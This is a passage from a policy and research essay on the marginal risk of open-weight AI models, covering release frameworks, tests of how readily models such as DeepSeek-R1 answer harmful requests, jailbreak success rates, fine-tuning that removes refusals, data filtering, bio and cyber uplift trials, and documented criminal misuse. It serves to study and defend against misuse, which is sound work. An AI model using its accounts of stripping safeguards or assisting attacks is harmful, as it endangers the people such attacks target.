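| 3. Existing defences | Organisations layer their protections, run the same search tools and pay outsiders to report flaws | Social media platforms can remove images, and a non-profit coordinates takedowns, but the software is already widespread |
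| 4. Evidence of added risk | The group knew of no successful malicious use of an open model | Open models had produced vast numbers of images, with documented victims; users can fine-tune a model to depict a specific person |
| 5. Ease of defence | Language models also improve defenders' tools, and defenders have better access to their own systems | The models run on a phone or laptop, so nobody can contain them; action against specially tailored models and against distribution is feasible |
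| 6. Assumptions | Defenders keep better access to the best tools and invest in them, and stronger models don't upset the balance | People will keep misusing models already released, and small or encrypted platforms will escape moderation |
| Result | Low marginal risk | Considerable marginal risk, and hard to defend against |

The most obvious difference is that the images had real victims, while the group could find no comparable cases of hacking. There are also other reasons to expect different answers. A company with a closed image generator can refuse to undress real people and lose hardly any legitimate business. A company whose closed model refused to look for security flaws would also turn away the people who repair them. Keeping a model closed therefore prevents more of the image abuse than of the hacking. A company that finds a flaw in its own software can also fix it before anyone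 attacks, but a woman whose face appears in a fake image has nothing to fix, and the image is taken down only after other people have seen it.

In response to the finding on images, Kapoor and colleagues favoured action against models tailored to this abuse and against the people distributing the images. They did not recommend withholding image generators, because capable ones were already on people's laptops. They acknowledged that their test can't settle whether to release a model, because it estimates a risk without weighing it against the benefits or considering the drawbacks of keeping the model closed.

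The finding on vulnerabilities is less well supported. It relied partly on an absence of known cases, and the group itself said that developers can't see what people do with open models. The absence is still some evidence, because successful hacks leave traces that security companies investigate, but it would be stronger evidence if someone had been able to monitor how the models were used.

Some supporters of openness objected to judging the weights by themselves. Basdevant, François and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models*, reported on a meeting of more than 40 people convened by Mozilla and Columbia University. They argued that safety depends on the whole system around a model, including its filters, its interface and the setting in which people use it. For instance, a request to find a flaw in a program doesn't show whether the person asking owns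 the program. This is a good reason to invest in defences outside the model, but a weaker argument for publishing weights, because whoever downloads them chooses what system to build and can leave the filters out.

### Whether the baseline rises with every release

If nine open image generators of similar quality are already available, a tenth adds very little risk, though the first may have added a great deal. If each developer compares its model only with what is already available, every model can pass the marginal-risk test while total risk keeps growing.

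Suppose, for example, that each new release raises the expected yearly harm from some kind of misuse by 10% over the level just before it. No single developer has added much, but after ten releases the harm is 1.1¹⁰, or about 2.6, times its original level. A regulator who measured from the original level and allowed an increase of at most 50% would have stopped the fifth release, since 1.1⁵ is about 1.6.

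The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), the first full edition of an expert assessment backed by some 30 countries, compares judging each open-weight release against the previous one to slowly boiling a frog. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) makes the same point about exponential growth and rejects the practice as "a slippery slope, and bad risk management policy".

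Measuring marginal risk from a fixed baseline requires agreement on what the baseline includes. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) raises the question of whether it should include existing AI systems and, if so, whether a company may count its own or only its competitors'. If companies may also count the models they expect competitors to release, each could behave recklessly on the grounds that the others will. The paper recommends stating any increase in risk in absolute terms, because a 5% increase in deaths from heart attacks would mean far more deaths than a 5% increase in deaths from shark attacks.

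Companies use several baselines, including human performance, according to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026), which warns that shifting baselines could hide a rise in overall risk. Google DeepMind's safety framework lets the company justify a deployment by how little risk it adds relative to competitors, and *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) marked the framework down for this. Google keeps its leading models closed, so the problem isn't confined to open weights.

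This criticism applies less to the original test than to some of its later uses. The test's second and third steps concern risks and defences in a world *without* open models. Read literally, they would not let the developer of a tenth open image generator count the other nine as part of the baseline. But the baseline would still include closed models, which keep improving, and Kapoor and colleagues also allowed other comparisons.

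A moving baseline also has some use for a developer deciding whether to release a single model. If nine equivalent models are already online, withholding the tenth protects almost nobody. But a government writing rules for all ten developers needs to know the total risk. The *International AI Safety Report* of January 2025 accordingly called for a stable limit on tolerable risk before anyone compares releases. It added that better defences could keep the marginal risk low even as models improve.

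So far there is no such limit. Every company assessed in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* scored below 25% on defining, in terms outsiders could verify, how much risk it would tolerate.

A baseline is even harder to find for risks that AI itself creates. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* recommends using marginal risk for harms that AI makes worse, such as cyberattacks, but not for new ones, such as an AI system acting against human control. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) sets out to estimate first the risk without language models and then what they add, and it also notes that loss-of-control scenarios have no such baseline. One could still ask how much open release adds to the danger from closed systems, but Kapoor and colleagues restricted their test to deliberate misuse and set aside AI takeover scenarios, which they called speculative. A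 reader worried mainly about misalignment will therefore learn little from the test's results.

### Who has to prove what

With so little evidence either way, the choice of policy depends heavily on who has to provide it. Kapoor and colleagues wanted researchers to reduce the uncertainty first. If the marginal risk then proved large enough, governments could consider intervening, for instance by strengthening likely targets of attack. They opposed imposing heavy compliance costs on open developers without sufficient justification. Seger and colleagues thought it prudent to assume that the next generation of models could cause extreme harm, and to prepare for that.

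The *International AI Safety Report* calls this choice an "evidence dilemma". A government that acts early may impose rules that turn out to be useless, while one that waits for better evidence may act too late.

A developer can publish withheld weights later but can't take them back once they are published. This favours a delay when a test gives worrying or unclear results and the possible harm is very large. It doesn't justify delaying every release, because people who would have used the model lose out in the meantime, and one company's restraint achieves little if a rival publishes something equivalent.

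Better testing may not settle whether to publish a model's weights. David Krueger, a machine-learning professor, told the Canadian House of Commons in February 2026 that existing tests can show an AI system to be dangerous but "cannot show that it is safe". *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026) quotes the remark and notes that Anthropic, after extensive testing, could not confidently rule out that its model Claude Opus 4.6 might help moderately resourced state programmes develop weapons of mass destruction. Developers may never be able to publish a strong model if they must prove it safe, but if critics must instead prove harm, they may succeed only after somebody has been hurt. It seems reasonable to require less proof of danger for a possible pandemic than for a wave of scam emails, though neither of the two groups worked out how much less.

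### Whether the findings of 2024 still hold

Kapoor and colleagues expected the risks to change as models and defences improved. According to the sixth step of their test, their finding on vulnerabilities would no longer hold if attackers gained tools as good as the defenders', or if stronger models shifted the balance between the two sides.

By 2026 there were reasons to doubt both assumptions. AISI had found that leading open models were only four to seven months behind closed ones on cyber tasks, so defenders who relied on closed models had only a short lead. Zhang cites an early poll of experts suggesting that AI may favour attackers, at least for a while. One reason is that AI tools still make mistakes. An attacker can try again after a failure, but a power company can't safely hand its defences to a system that is sometimes wrong. This evidence doesn't show that open models in early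 2024 were more dangerous than Kapoor and colleagues thought, but it does mean that their result is no defence of a model released two years later. Uplift trials and cyber evaluations have since tested newer models directly.

The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* recommends that developers repeat the relevant tests after any significant change to a model's training, tool use or release method. This is sensible before publication, but afterwards other people make many of the important changes, such as connecting the model to other software, and they have no duty to test anything.

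### How far the test was accepted

The idea of marginal risk spread quickly. The US Commerce Department used it in 2024, and in January 2025 the *International AI Safety Report* found a "high-level consensus" that people should judge the risks of openness this way. The evidence it reviewed varied by type of misuse. Chatbots from 2023 had not significantly increased biological risks, but the open release of image generators had led to many more non-consensual intimate images and more sexual images of children. The report also found that most research still did not measure the marginal risk of open models.

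A year later Bengio and colleagues were more guarded. Their February 2026 edition calls marginal risk "one approach" and stresses how hard it is to estimate a model's effect on overall risk once people use it in many settings. It repeats the warning that increases in risk that look acceptable can accumulate. It also says that developers should test what a malicious person could do by fine-tuning a model before releasing its weights, and that it is unclear who should be held responsible for harm when someone modifies a model. The proposals published in 2026 still use the marginal-risk test, so the change of wording doesn't mean experts had abandoned it.

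Zhang, in a master's project at Tsinghua University, tried to improve the first step by describing attackers by six attributes: technical skill, knowledge of the field, organisation, infrastructure, money and time. Developers often leave unclear which attackers they have in mind, but a model's clear instructions for a basic laboratory procedure might help an amateur a good deal and a state weapons laboratory not at all. Zhang wanted developers to fix the description before running their tests, as medical researchers register a trial's plan in advance, so that they can't choose a convenient attacker after seeing the results.

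The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* goes further by covering the whole decision to release. Its sponsors are Concordia AI, a social enterprise working on AI safety, and Z.ai, which develops GLM and has a commercial interest in rules that permit open release. They recommend comparing a new model with existing tools and closed models, as in the marginal-risk test. They also want developers to attack their own model before publishing it, by removing its safeguards and fine-tuning it for harmful tasks. Developers should then judge the model by the most dangerous version that a well-resourced attacker could produce, because one skilled team can repost that version for ordinary users who couldn't have made it alone.

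The framework allows less dangerous capability in open models than in closed ones, because developers lose control of a model once they publish its weights. The permitted level also depends on how well the receiving society can defend itself. Developers place each model in one of three zones. They may publish the weights in the green zone, must restrict or stage the release in the yellow zone, and must suspend it in the red zone. They should also periodically review whether a series of small increases has added up to a larger one.

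One provision still ties scrutiny to a moving baseline, the closed frontier. Open models that surpass the frontier receive the most intensive scrutiny, and those well below it receive a lighter check. As closed models improve, a developer could publish a model next year after a light check, even though the same model would have needed thorough testing this year. Seger and colleagues had avoided defining dangerous models relative to the frontier for this reason. The framework also has fixed limits, called red lines, but a light check might not detect that a model had crossed one.

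Z.ai released GLM-5.3 in stages. Selected security organisations first tested the model under controlled conditions. The company then widened access and offered an API, and it published the weights only after completing its safety evaluations. Seger and colleagues had recommended much the same sequence in 2023, though they thought that for some models, publishing the weights should wait until society had better defences.

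The framework does not list loss of control among the risks that open release makes worse. Concordia AI and Z.ai saw no substantial evidence that publishing weights increases this risk compared with keeping them closed, and they plan to add it if such evidence appears. Their red lines still cover loss of control, so a developer should suspend the release of a model that crosses one.

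## Experiments on safeguards and on help with biological and cyber attacks

Experiments can supply some of the evidence that Kapoor and colleagues found missing. Researchers have studied whether safeguards survive the release of a model's weights, and whether access to a model helps people carry out biological or cyber attacks. The results on safeguards are fairly clear, but those on attacks are harder to interpret because most studies with human participants were small and the best one used closed models.

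### How readily R1 helped with harmful requests

Fine-tuning can remove a model's trained refusals. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* points out that this is also a problem for closed models whose developers let customers fine-tune them. R1 often did not refuse harmful requests even without fine-tuning.

Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *The Hidden Risks of Large Reasoning Models*, published tests of R1 within a month of its release. They compared it with V3, its base model, and with o3-mini, a closed reasoning model from OpenAI. They also tested Meta's Llama 3.3 and R1-70b, which DeepSeek had made by fine-tuning Llama 3.3 on R1's outputs. They could therefore compare each DeepSeek reasoning model with the same model before its reasoning training.

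The harmful requests came from four test sets. The largest has 5,694 prompts, based on what government regulations and company policies prohibit. The others concern computer security: 377 requests for help with cyberattacks, 500 tasks in which the model might run harmful code, and 200 spear-phishing conversations, in which the model is instructed to deceive a particular victim played by another model. OpenAI's GPT-4o judged the responses. It counted a phishing conversation as safe if the model never tried to deceive the victim, and any other response as safe only if nothing in it would help with the harmful request.

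| Model | Weights | General harms: safe | Cyberattacks: safe | Running code: safe | Spear phishing: safe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | Open | 51.6% | 7.4% | 49.6% | 0% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | Open | 38.8% | 14.6% | 82.2% | 0% |
| R1-70b | Open | 46.0% | 22.3% | 43.2% | 0% |
| Llama 3.3 | Open | 52.9% | 27.1% | 70.4% | 4.0% |
| o3-mini | Closed | 70.1% | 80.9% | 95.4% | 95.0% |

R1 gave some help with over 90% of the cyberattack requests, while o3-mini did so with under 20%. Open weights alone don't explain the difference, since DeepSeek could have trained R1 to refuse more before publishing it. R1-70b scored below Llama 3.3 on every test, which suggests that DeepSeek's fine-tuning undid some of Meta's safety training. R1 was safer than V3 on general harms but less safe on cyberattacks and code. Zhou and colleagues suspected that R1 had had too little safety training. They couldn't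 see how OpenAI's safety mechanisms worked, so filters outside the model may account for part of o3-mini's better safety results.

o3-mini's lead over R1 shrank when the researchers used jailbreaks, which are prompts worded to get past a model's refusals. The jailbreaks got harmful answers from R1 84% of the time and from o3-mini 77% of the time.

R1's users can also read its reasoning, which sometimes contained harmful information even when R1 refused the request in its final answer. Zhou and colleagues judged the reasoning separately and found it less safe than the answers. On the code tasks, for example, 39% of the reasoning was safe, compared with 50% of the answers.

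### Why a refusal rate does not measure danger

These scores are useful to a company that builds a product on R1, because most of its customers will use the model without modifying it. The scores are much weaker evidence of what a determined attacker could do.

Wallace, Watkins and colleagues at OpenAI objected in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025) that refusal tests examine only the version of a model that its developer released. On a set of written questions about biological threats, the released version of OpenAI's gpt-oss scored zero because it refused to answer. A version that the team had modified for the study scored above the expert baseline of about 20%.

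Refusal rates can exaggerate danger too. A weak model that answers every question about viruses incorrectly gets a very poor safety score but gives no useful help. Zhou and colleagues therefore also rated how capable the models were when they complied. In the phishing test, Llama 3.3 attacked in 96% of conversations and R1 in all of them, so their refusal rates were almost identical, but R1 scored 3.8 out of 5 for persuasion and Llama 3.3 only 2.1. The victim and the grader were both language models (the grader was Llama 3.3 itself), so the test doesn't show how many real employees R1 would have fooled.

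A developer can also raise a model's safety score by making it refuse more requests, including harmless ones. Zhou and colleagues tested models on 250 harmless requests that sound suspicious. The safest model in the other tests, o3-mini, refused the most, about 7%. R1-70b also made mistakes, such as replying that it had no access to internal company information when asked about Harry Potter's criminal history.

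### Models that never learned the dangerous material

Since people can remove refusals, some researchers have tried to keep dangerous knowledge out of the model. Most earlier safeguards altered a finished model, and researchers could undo them with a few hundred steps of fine-tuning or fewer (each step is one small adjustment to the weights), because the knowledge was still in the weights. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) instead filtered the training text so that the model would contain little dangerous knowledge for fine-tuning to recover.

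The researchers first compiled a list of terms from papers on potentially hazardous biology. Their software kept documents with few or none of these terms, more than 90% of the total, and flagged the rest. The strictest filter discarded every flagged document. A milder filter used a small language model to check the flagged documents from the last stage of training and restore the harmless ones. Filtering took less than 1% of the computing power needed for training. The researchers then trained several models with 6.9 billion weights each on equal amounts of text, some on filtered text and others on unfiltered text.

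O'Brien and colleagues tested what the models had learned with questions about biology that is related to weapons but harmless in itself. Models can do well on multiple-choice tests like this one without knowing the answers. Always picking the longest of the four options would have scored 46%, compared with 25% for random guessing. The group therefore removed every question that three other models could answer from the options alone. They also made a version in which a model never saw the options side by side, and the filtered models did no better than chance on it. The filtered models' general knowledge seemed unaffected.

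The researchers then tried to undo the filtering by fine-tuning the models on about 300 million tokens (word fragments) of text like what they had removed. The filtered models resisted this for up to 10,000 steps, more than ten times as long as models whose safeguards were added after training. They also withstood fine-tuning on ordinary text, which quickly disabled the other safeguards. A hospital adapting a model to its own records might therefore remove those other safeguards accidentally.

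O'Brien and colleagues admitted that ten thousand steps isn't many in absolute terms, and an attacker who can manage a hundred can continue at little extra cost. They thought finding good enough text would be a bigger obstacle. Other researchers had spent more than $200,000 producing the fairly harmless test questions and documents that the group used.

The filtered models could still use dangerous information in a prompt, and they did well on the test when given a passage containing the answer. An attacker might therefore connect such a model to a search engine, though O'Brien and colleagues noted that the model would add less in that case, because the attacker could also read the search results himself. A second type of safeguard, which disrupts a finished model's processing of hazardous topics, made the supplied passages much less useful. But no defence the team tested withstood fine-tuning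 combined with supplied passages.

Filtering training data is probably better at keeping facts out of a model than at preventing bad behavior. Other groups had removed toxic and other harmful text from training data and found that some of the resulting models were easier to prompt into bad behavior. O'Brien and colleagues suggested that a model needs precise information from a small number of documents to explain a laboratory technique, but not to become abusive.

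OpenAI's experience with gpt-oss was less encouraging. The company filtered out hazardous biology and roughly halved several biology datasets, yet Wallace and colleagues found that the model did about as well on biology tests as o4-mini, a closed OpenAI model of similar general ability whose biology data had not been halved. The two studies don't necessarily conflict. Halving the material on a subject still leaves plenty to learn from, while O'Brien's group discarded almost everything that mentioned the subject. The comparison with o4-mini was also imprecise, because the two models differed in other ways. O'Brien and colleagues tested only small models that could not compete even with others of their size, so their success may not carry over to a model as large as gpt-oss.

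### Early experiments on biological attacks

Measuring what a model knows doesn't show how much it would help someone. Zhang describes three common ways to study misuse: automated tests, attempts by experts to draw out dangerous behavior, and uplift trials with human participants. Uplift trials measure help most directly, but they are slow and need a comparison group that works without the model.

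The experiment most closely tied to open weights had no such group. Gopal, Helm-Burger and colleagues (2023), in *Will releasing the weights of future large language models grant widespread access*, organised a hackathon at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Seventeen people, from novices to graduate students in biology, spent one to three hours investigating whether a terrorist could obtain the virus behind the 1918 influenza pandemic. The organisers chose this virus because most people today have some immunity to it. Each participant could search the web and query two versions of Llama 2, Meta's own and one modified to stop refusing requests.

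The organisers wanted to see what somebody would gain by removing a model's safeguards. They told participants to make their pretended motives obvious so that Meta's version would refuse, as a future model with perfect safeguards would. Meta's version refused almost every openly malicious request, and the modified version nearly always tried to answer.

No participant gathered enough information to obtain the virus, though one came very close. The modified model's output included made-up facts and references, which wasted a lot of the participants' time. When participants missed something important, the organisers asked the modified model about it themselves and found that it could supply the information when asked the right question. This is weak evidence about novices, because the organisers already knew what to ask.

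Gopal and colleagues concluded that publishing the weights of more capable future models would give more people the ability to acquire pandemic viruses. Critics replied that the participants might have learned just as much from the web alone. The researchers had anticipated this and argued that a model doesn't need to reveal secret information to be dangerous, since it can save people time and make a project look feasible. That is plausible, but a control group using only the internet would have shown how much time the model saved. Members of the team later accepted that, without such a group, their paper did not show that the open models of 2023 significantly increased the risk of bioterrorism by non-experts, though they stood by their conclusion about future models.

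The web essay *Propaganda or Science* makes a similar complaint about the wider literature. Its author checked every source on biological risk in a policy paper that favoured restricting powerful open models. According to the essay, the best evidence was a set of statements by Anthropic based on data nobody outside the company could see, and the rest depended on a single experiment without a control group.

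Two studies published in January 2024 included comparison groups that had only the internet. In one, Mouton, Lucas and Guest at RAND, an American research organisation, had 15 small teams each plan a biological attack in one of four fictional scenarios. Some teams had only the internet, and others also had one of two language models. Experts scored how workable the plans were, and there was no statistically significant difference between the two groups' scores.

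The models in RAND's study still had their safeguards. Some teams complained about refusals, and others had to spend time checking false information. The highest-scoring plan came from an extra team with experience in jailbreaking. RAND's researchers examined that team's conversations with the model and attributed its success mainly to careful reading of the scientific literature, rather than to getting past safeguards that may have held the other teams back. With so few teams, the study could have detected only a large effect.

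OpenAI ran a larger trial with 50 biologists, who had doctorates and laboratory experience, and 50 students who had taken at least one university biology course. It randomly gave half of each group the internet alone and the other half the internet plus GPT-4. The biologists with GPT-4 got a research version that would answer dangerous questions. Participants answered questions on different stages of creating a biological threat, and graders scored their accuracy out of ten. GPT-4 raised the average score by 0.88 points among biologists and 0.25 among students, but neither difference was statistically significant. Fifty biologists were too few to tell whether their higher scores reflected a small real benefit or chance.

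Both studies tested closed models, although a version of GPT-4 without refusals is a reasonable substitute for an open-weight model of the same ability. They also tested only planning and written answers, and someone who can write a correct procedure may still be unable to carry it out.

### The laboratory trial of 153 novices

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the first large trial to put novices in a laboratory, which ran in Cambridge, Massachusetts, from June to August 2025. The researchers recruited 153 people, mostly undergraduates, with at most two weeks' experience of the main techniques. They randomly assigned 77 to use the internet and language models and 76 to use the internet alone. Participants could attend up to 39 four-hour sessions, and the staff who assessed their work didn't know which group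 they were in.

The participants worked alone with a harmless virus on five tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence. The main measure was how many completed the three central tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Nobody taught them the techniques or told them which materials to choose. The model group could use the best closed models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, including o3. The companies' safety classifiers, which normally block dangerous conversations, were turned off. This makes the trial relevant to open-weight models, since anyone who downloads one can run it without such filters.

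Four people in the model group and five in the internet group completed the central tasks. The table gives the main results. A ratio above 1 means the model group did better.

| Outcome | With models | Internet only | Ratio | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three central tasks, as observed | 5.2% | 6.6% | 0.79 | 0.24 to 2.62 |
| Growing cells, as observed | 68.8% | 55.3% | 1.25 | |
| Three central tasks, estimated from all the data | | | 1.32 | 0.69 to 2.35 |
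| A typical task, estimated from all the data | | | 1.42 | 0.74 to 2.62 |

So few people finished that one more or one fewer success would have changed the first result considerably. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% without models and 40% with them. At the rates they saw, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a true doubling of the odds of success, so the lack of a significant difference is poor evidence that the models had no effect.

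The team combined the results of all five tasks in a statistical model that allowed for differences between tasks and between people, and estimated that access to language models would make novices about 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task of this kind. The team chose this analysis after seeing the low completion rates, so it deserves less weight than the measure they had registered in advance.

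The interval from 0.74 to 2.62 is wide. Suppose that 10 in 100 novices would complete a task with only the internet. With language models, the best estimate is 14, but the interval runs from 7 to 26, so the models might have slightly hindered people, made no difference or more than doubled their chances. The analysis put the probability that they helped at about 86%. A tenfold improvement lies far outside the interval, so the trial is good evidence against claims that the models of mid-2025 turned novices into competent virologists. The trial can't rule out a benefit large enough to worry a government, because even a small increase in the number of capable people could matter if one of them could start a pandemic.

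Other results suggest that the models helped somewhat. Participants with models got further through the tasks, leading at 21 of the 22 steps the team tracked. They also grew cells successfully about six days sooner. But the models often gave wrong answers about which DNA fragments and reagents to use, and novices may not have known enough to notice. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, perhaps because laboratory technique is easier to learn by watching someone than by reading instructions.

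Some features of the trial probably made the models look less useful than they could be. Participants had only four hours of training with them, and 40% of the model group never uploaded a photograph of their work for advice. But people who used the models more did no better at growing cells, so heavier use alone might not have helped. The trial was easier than a real attack because the team supplied the laboratory and materials and split the work into separate tasks. Its funders included the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI companies, which had a representative on the advisory board but no authority over the design.

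Hong and colleagues warned against using their findings as a worst-case estimate, since models and people's skill in using them keep improving. Open models are several months behind closed ones, so the findings apply best to open models from around the end of 2025 and less well to later ones.

### OpenAI's attempt to make gpt-oss dangerous

OpenAI tried to estimate the worst case before it released gpt-oss in August 2025. Wallace and colleagues trained the larger version to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking. They assumed an attacker with technical expertise and millions of dollars' worth of computing power, but unable to build such a model from scratch. The study had no human participants, so it measured the model's abilities rather than uplift.

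In biology, the modified model did slightly better than o3 on one of OpenAI's four main tests and worse on the other three. On additional tests run with SecureBio, a non-profit, it scored about the same as o3. OpenAI had judged o3 to be below its "High" risk level, at which a model could give novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. The modified model was much worse than human experts at finding errors in laboratory procedures.

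Modified gpt-oss generally outperformed other open-weight models, but often by a small margin. It scored three to five points higher on the SecureBio tests than a version of DeepSeek's R1 with web access. Its lead over R1 and two other Chinese models on written questions about biological threats was within the margin of error. Both the modified and original versions of gpt-oss were clearly better than all three on a new test of practical laboratory problems. OpenAI concluded that the release might add a little to the biological capabilities already available but would not substantially advance them.

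OpenAI was judging its own product, but not all of the study's weaknesses favour the company. Wallace and colleagues did not give the rival models the same training, which would probably have improved them and made gpt-oss seem to add less. However, the training sets were small and the software tools basic, so the study may understate what a more resourceful attacker could get out of gpt-oss.

The laboratory trial also supports OpenAI's conclusion, at least for novices. Its participants had access to o3 and other models at least as good and, on the best estimate, gained only modestly. They would probably not have done much better with modified gpt-oss. Neither study shows how much the model would help a trained biologist.

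The extra training barely improved the model's hacking. Its score on professional-level security puzzles rose slightly, but within the margin of error, and stayed below o3's. On longer attacks in simulated networks, every model failed unless it received hints. The original gpt-oss had never refused these tasks, so removing refusals did not help. It mostly failed for ordinary reasons, such as wasting time on slow commands or abandoning a promising approach. Wallace and colleagues estimated that the model would need 367 attempts per puzzle to solve three-quarters of the professional-level set. An attacker searching published code for flaws could make that many attempts, but one trying to stay hidden inside a company's network could not.

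### Attacks on simulated networks

Closed models soon got much better at long attacks. In March 2026 AISI reported that it had tested seven of them, released between August 2024 and February 2026, on a simulated company network. A complete attack took 32 steps. With the same computing budget, OpenAI's GPT-4o completed an average of 1.7 steps and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 an average of 9.8. The best single attempt completed 22. Increasing the budget tenfold raised performance by up to 59% and required no extra skill from the user. The models made little progress on a second network, which simulated an industrial control system.

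The following month, Anthropic's Mythos Preview completed all 32 steps in three out of ten attempts. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then did so in two out of ten. All of these results came from closed models.

In AISI's July 2026 comparison, the open-weight GLM-5.2 performed only about as well as Claude Opus 4.5 on such networks, and much worse than Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. It still did much better than OpenAI had been able to get gpt-oss to do a year earlier, though on different networks.

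The simulated networks were easier targets than a well-defended company's network. They had no security staff trying to stop the attack, and setting off alarms did not count against a model. AISI's tests measured what a model can do by itself. A skilled hacker who steps in when the model gets stuck might get considerably further, while a novice might not know what to do with the access the model gained.

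## Recorded misuse and the limits of the record

Predictions about how people would misuse open models began within days of the LLaMA leak. Jeffrey Ladish, a security specialist who had worked at Anthropic, wrote, "Get ready for loads of personalized spam and phishing attempts," in a tweet that gHacks' *Brace for impact* reproduced. He called the release of such models a terrible idea.

Sayash Kapoor, who later co-led the marginal-risk paper, and his Princeton colleague Arvind Narayanan were more doubtful. They explained why that same week in *The LLaMA is out of the bag*, an essay in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology. Slightly weaker models, such as GPT-J, had been available for years, yet Kapoor and Narayanan could find no documented malicious use outside a research study. They thought the cost of writing lies had never held propagandists back, and that the hard part for spammers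 was probably finding the few people who would fall for a scam. They wrote that if there were still no reports of malicious use after a few months, people should rethink the risk.

Kapoor and Narayanan soon added two qualifications. Criminals had been experimenting with ChatGPT to write malware, and the pair said it would count against open release if such malware appeared in real attacks, or if open models enabled more of this misuse than ChatGPT did. They also stopped relying on a paper claiming that scammers make their emails implausible on purpose, to attract only the most gullible. Jenna Burrell, who had done years of field research, had told them that her evidence didn't support the claim.

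### Spam and phishing

In an April 2024 interview, *AI Security with Jeffrey Ladish* (Filan, 2024), Ladish still described mass phishing with individually tailored emails as something he expected to happen. He said anyone could already get ChatGPT to look up a person online and write that person a convincing email, as long as the user didn't mention phishing. He also accepted marginal risk as the right measure of harm. By that measure, his example weakens his earlier tweet, because a criminal who could use ChatGPT had little need for LLaMA.

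The best evidence on spam came a year later from researchers at Columbia University, the University of Chicago and the security company Barracuda, who ran software that detects AI-written text on hundreds of thousands of malicious emails. They calibrated it on emails from before ChatGPT's launch, which people had almost certainly written. Wang (2025) reported in *AI Now Powers Over Half of Spam Emails, Columbia Engineering Research Finds* that they found AI had generated at least 51% of the spam. The share was only about 14% for business email compromise, in which a criminal poses as a colleague or supplier to obtain a payment.

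Ladish was therefore right that spammers would adopt language models, but the study gives much less support to the rest of his prediction. Attackers mostly used AI to polish their English and to produce several versions of the same message, and they used it less in the more targeted kind of attack. The 51% is also a share of spam, so it doesn't show that the amount of spam grew. A spammer who has a model write the million emails he would have sent anyway raises the share without sending more email. *AI Now Creates 51% of Spam* (Shein, 2025) reported that Asaf Cidon, one of the researchers, was not worried as long as AI-generated spam remained text.

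The detection software can't identify which model wrote an email, so nobody knows how much of this spam came from LLaMA or its successors. The study also covered only emails that Barracuda had caught, so it would have missed any that AI helped get past the filters.

Kapoor and Narayanan's view of the bottleneck fits these results fairly well, but their statement that there were no documented cases was soon out of date.

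### Chatbots for sale to criminals

By the summer of 2023, sellers on underground forums were offering chatbots for crime under names such as WormGPT and FraudGPT. *Malla* (Lin, Liao and colleagues, 2024) studied 14 commercial services of this kind and 198 free projects on the chatbot-hosting sites Poe and FlowGPT. It identified the underlying model for all the projects and seven of the services.

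| Underlying model | Access | Commercial services | Free projects |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | Closed | 3 | 174 |
| GPT-4 | Closed | 0 | 6 |
| Davinci-002 and Davinci-003 (OpenAI) | Closed | 3 | 0 |
| Claude (two versions) | Closed | 0 | 16 |
| Luna AI Llama2 Uncensored | Open | 1 | 0 |
| Pygmalion-13B, based on LLaMA | Open | 0 | 2 |

Closed models generally suited this trade better in 2023, and 202 of these 205 products used them. The free projects mostly relied on jailbreaks, but the three services built on OpenAI's older Davinci models didn't need any. The Davinci models were also better than the two open ones at writing malicious code and phishing material.

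OpenAI could withdraw its models, and it retired both Davinci models in January 2024, whereas anyone could download Luna and Pygmalion from Hugging Face. Such control matters only if the company or host enforces its rules. Lin and colleagues found a seller advertising on Poe, against the site's policies, throughout their observations from July 2023 to March 2024.

The figures are less complete for the paid services. The researchers couldn't obtain samples of five of them, including WormGPT, which took in more than $28,000 in two months. They paid for WormGPT but never received access, and other buyers made the same complaint. The security company SlashNext reported in 2023 that WormGPT used GPT-J. If so, it was built on an open model released nearly two years before LLaMA leaked.

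The products that did work were not very good. In a survey of 83 people, participants recognised 78% of the phishing emails these products generated, compared with 69% of ordinary phishing emails from before GPT-3.5. The AI emails more often made urgent demands for account details or money, which made people suspicious. The survey tested only the writing, because participants didn't see the sender's address or any links, and later models write better.

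### Malware in real attacks

A clearer case of an open model being used in an attack came in July 2025, when Ukraine's computer emergency response team, CERT-UA, reported that hackers had emailed malware called LAMEHUG to government officials. CERT-UA linked the hackers, with moderate confidence, to APT28, a group connected with Russian military intelligence. The malware sent written instructions to Qwen2.5-Coder, an open-weight model from Alibaba, and ran the commands it returned, which gathered information about the computer and copied documents.

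This meets one of the conditions that Kapoor and Narayanan had said would count against open release, but it doesn't show much marginal risk. The commands were routine, and a programmer could have written them into the malware in advance. A closed model would probably have worked too. Google later described experimental malware that queried Gemini, Google's closed model, for help disguising its code.

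The hackers also used Qwen through Hugging Face's online service instead of running it themselves, so the service could have cut them off, as a closed developer could. An attacker who runs an open model on someone else's computers gives up much of the secrecy an open model allows.

Reports of malware can also overstate misuse. In August 2025 the security company ESET reported finding ransomware that used OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b on a local machine. The program turned out to be a prototype by researchers at New York University, and nobody had used it in an attack.

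### Intimate images and child abuse material

The harm from open image generators is much clearer. In October 2023 the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that works to remove child sexual abuse images from the internet, reported that users of one dark-web forum had posted 20,254 AI-generated images in a month. Its analysts examined 11,108 of them and judged nearly 3,000 to be criminal under British law. Offenders favoured Stable Diffusion. They could download everything they needed and make the images offline without being detected.

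In most of these cases, a closed model would not have worked for the offenders, at least if its developer tried to prevent abuse. They wanted to fine-tune the model on pictures of particular victims, which few closed services would allow.

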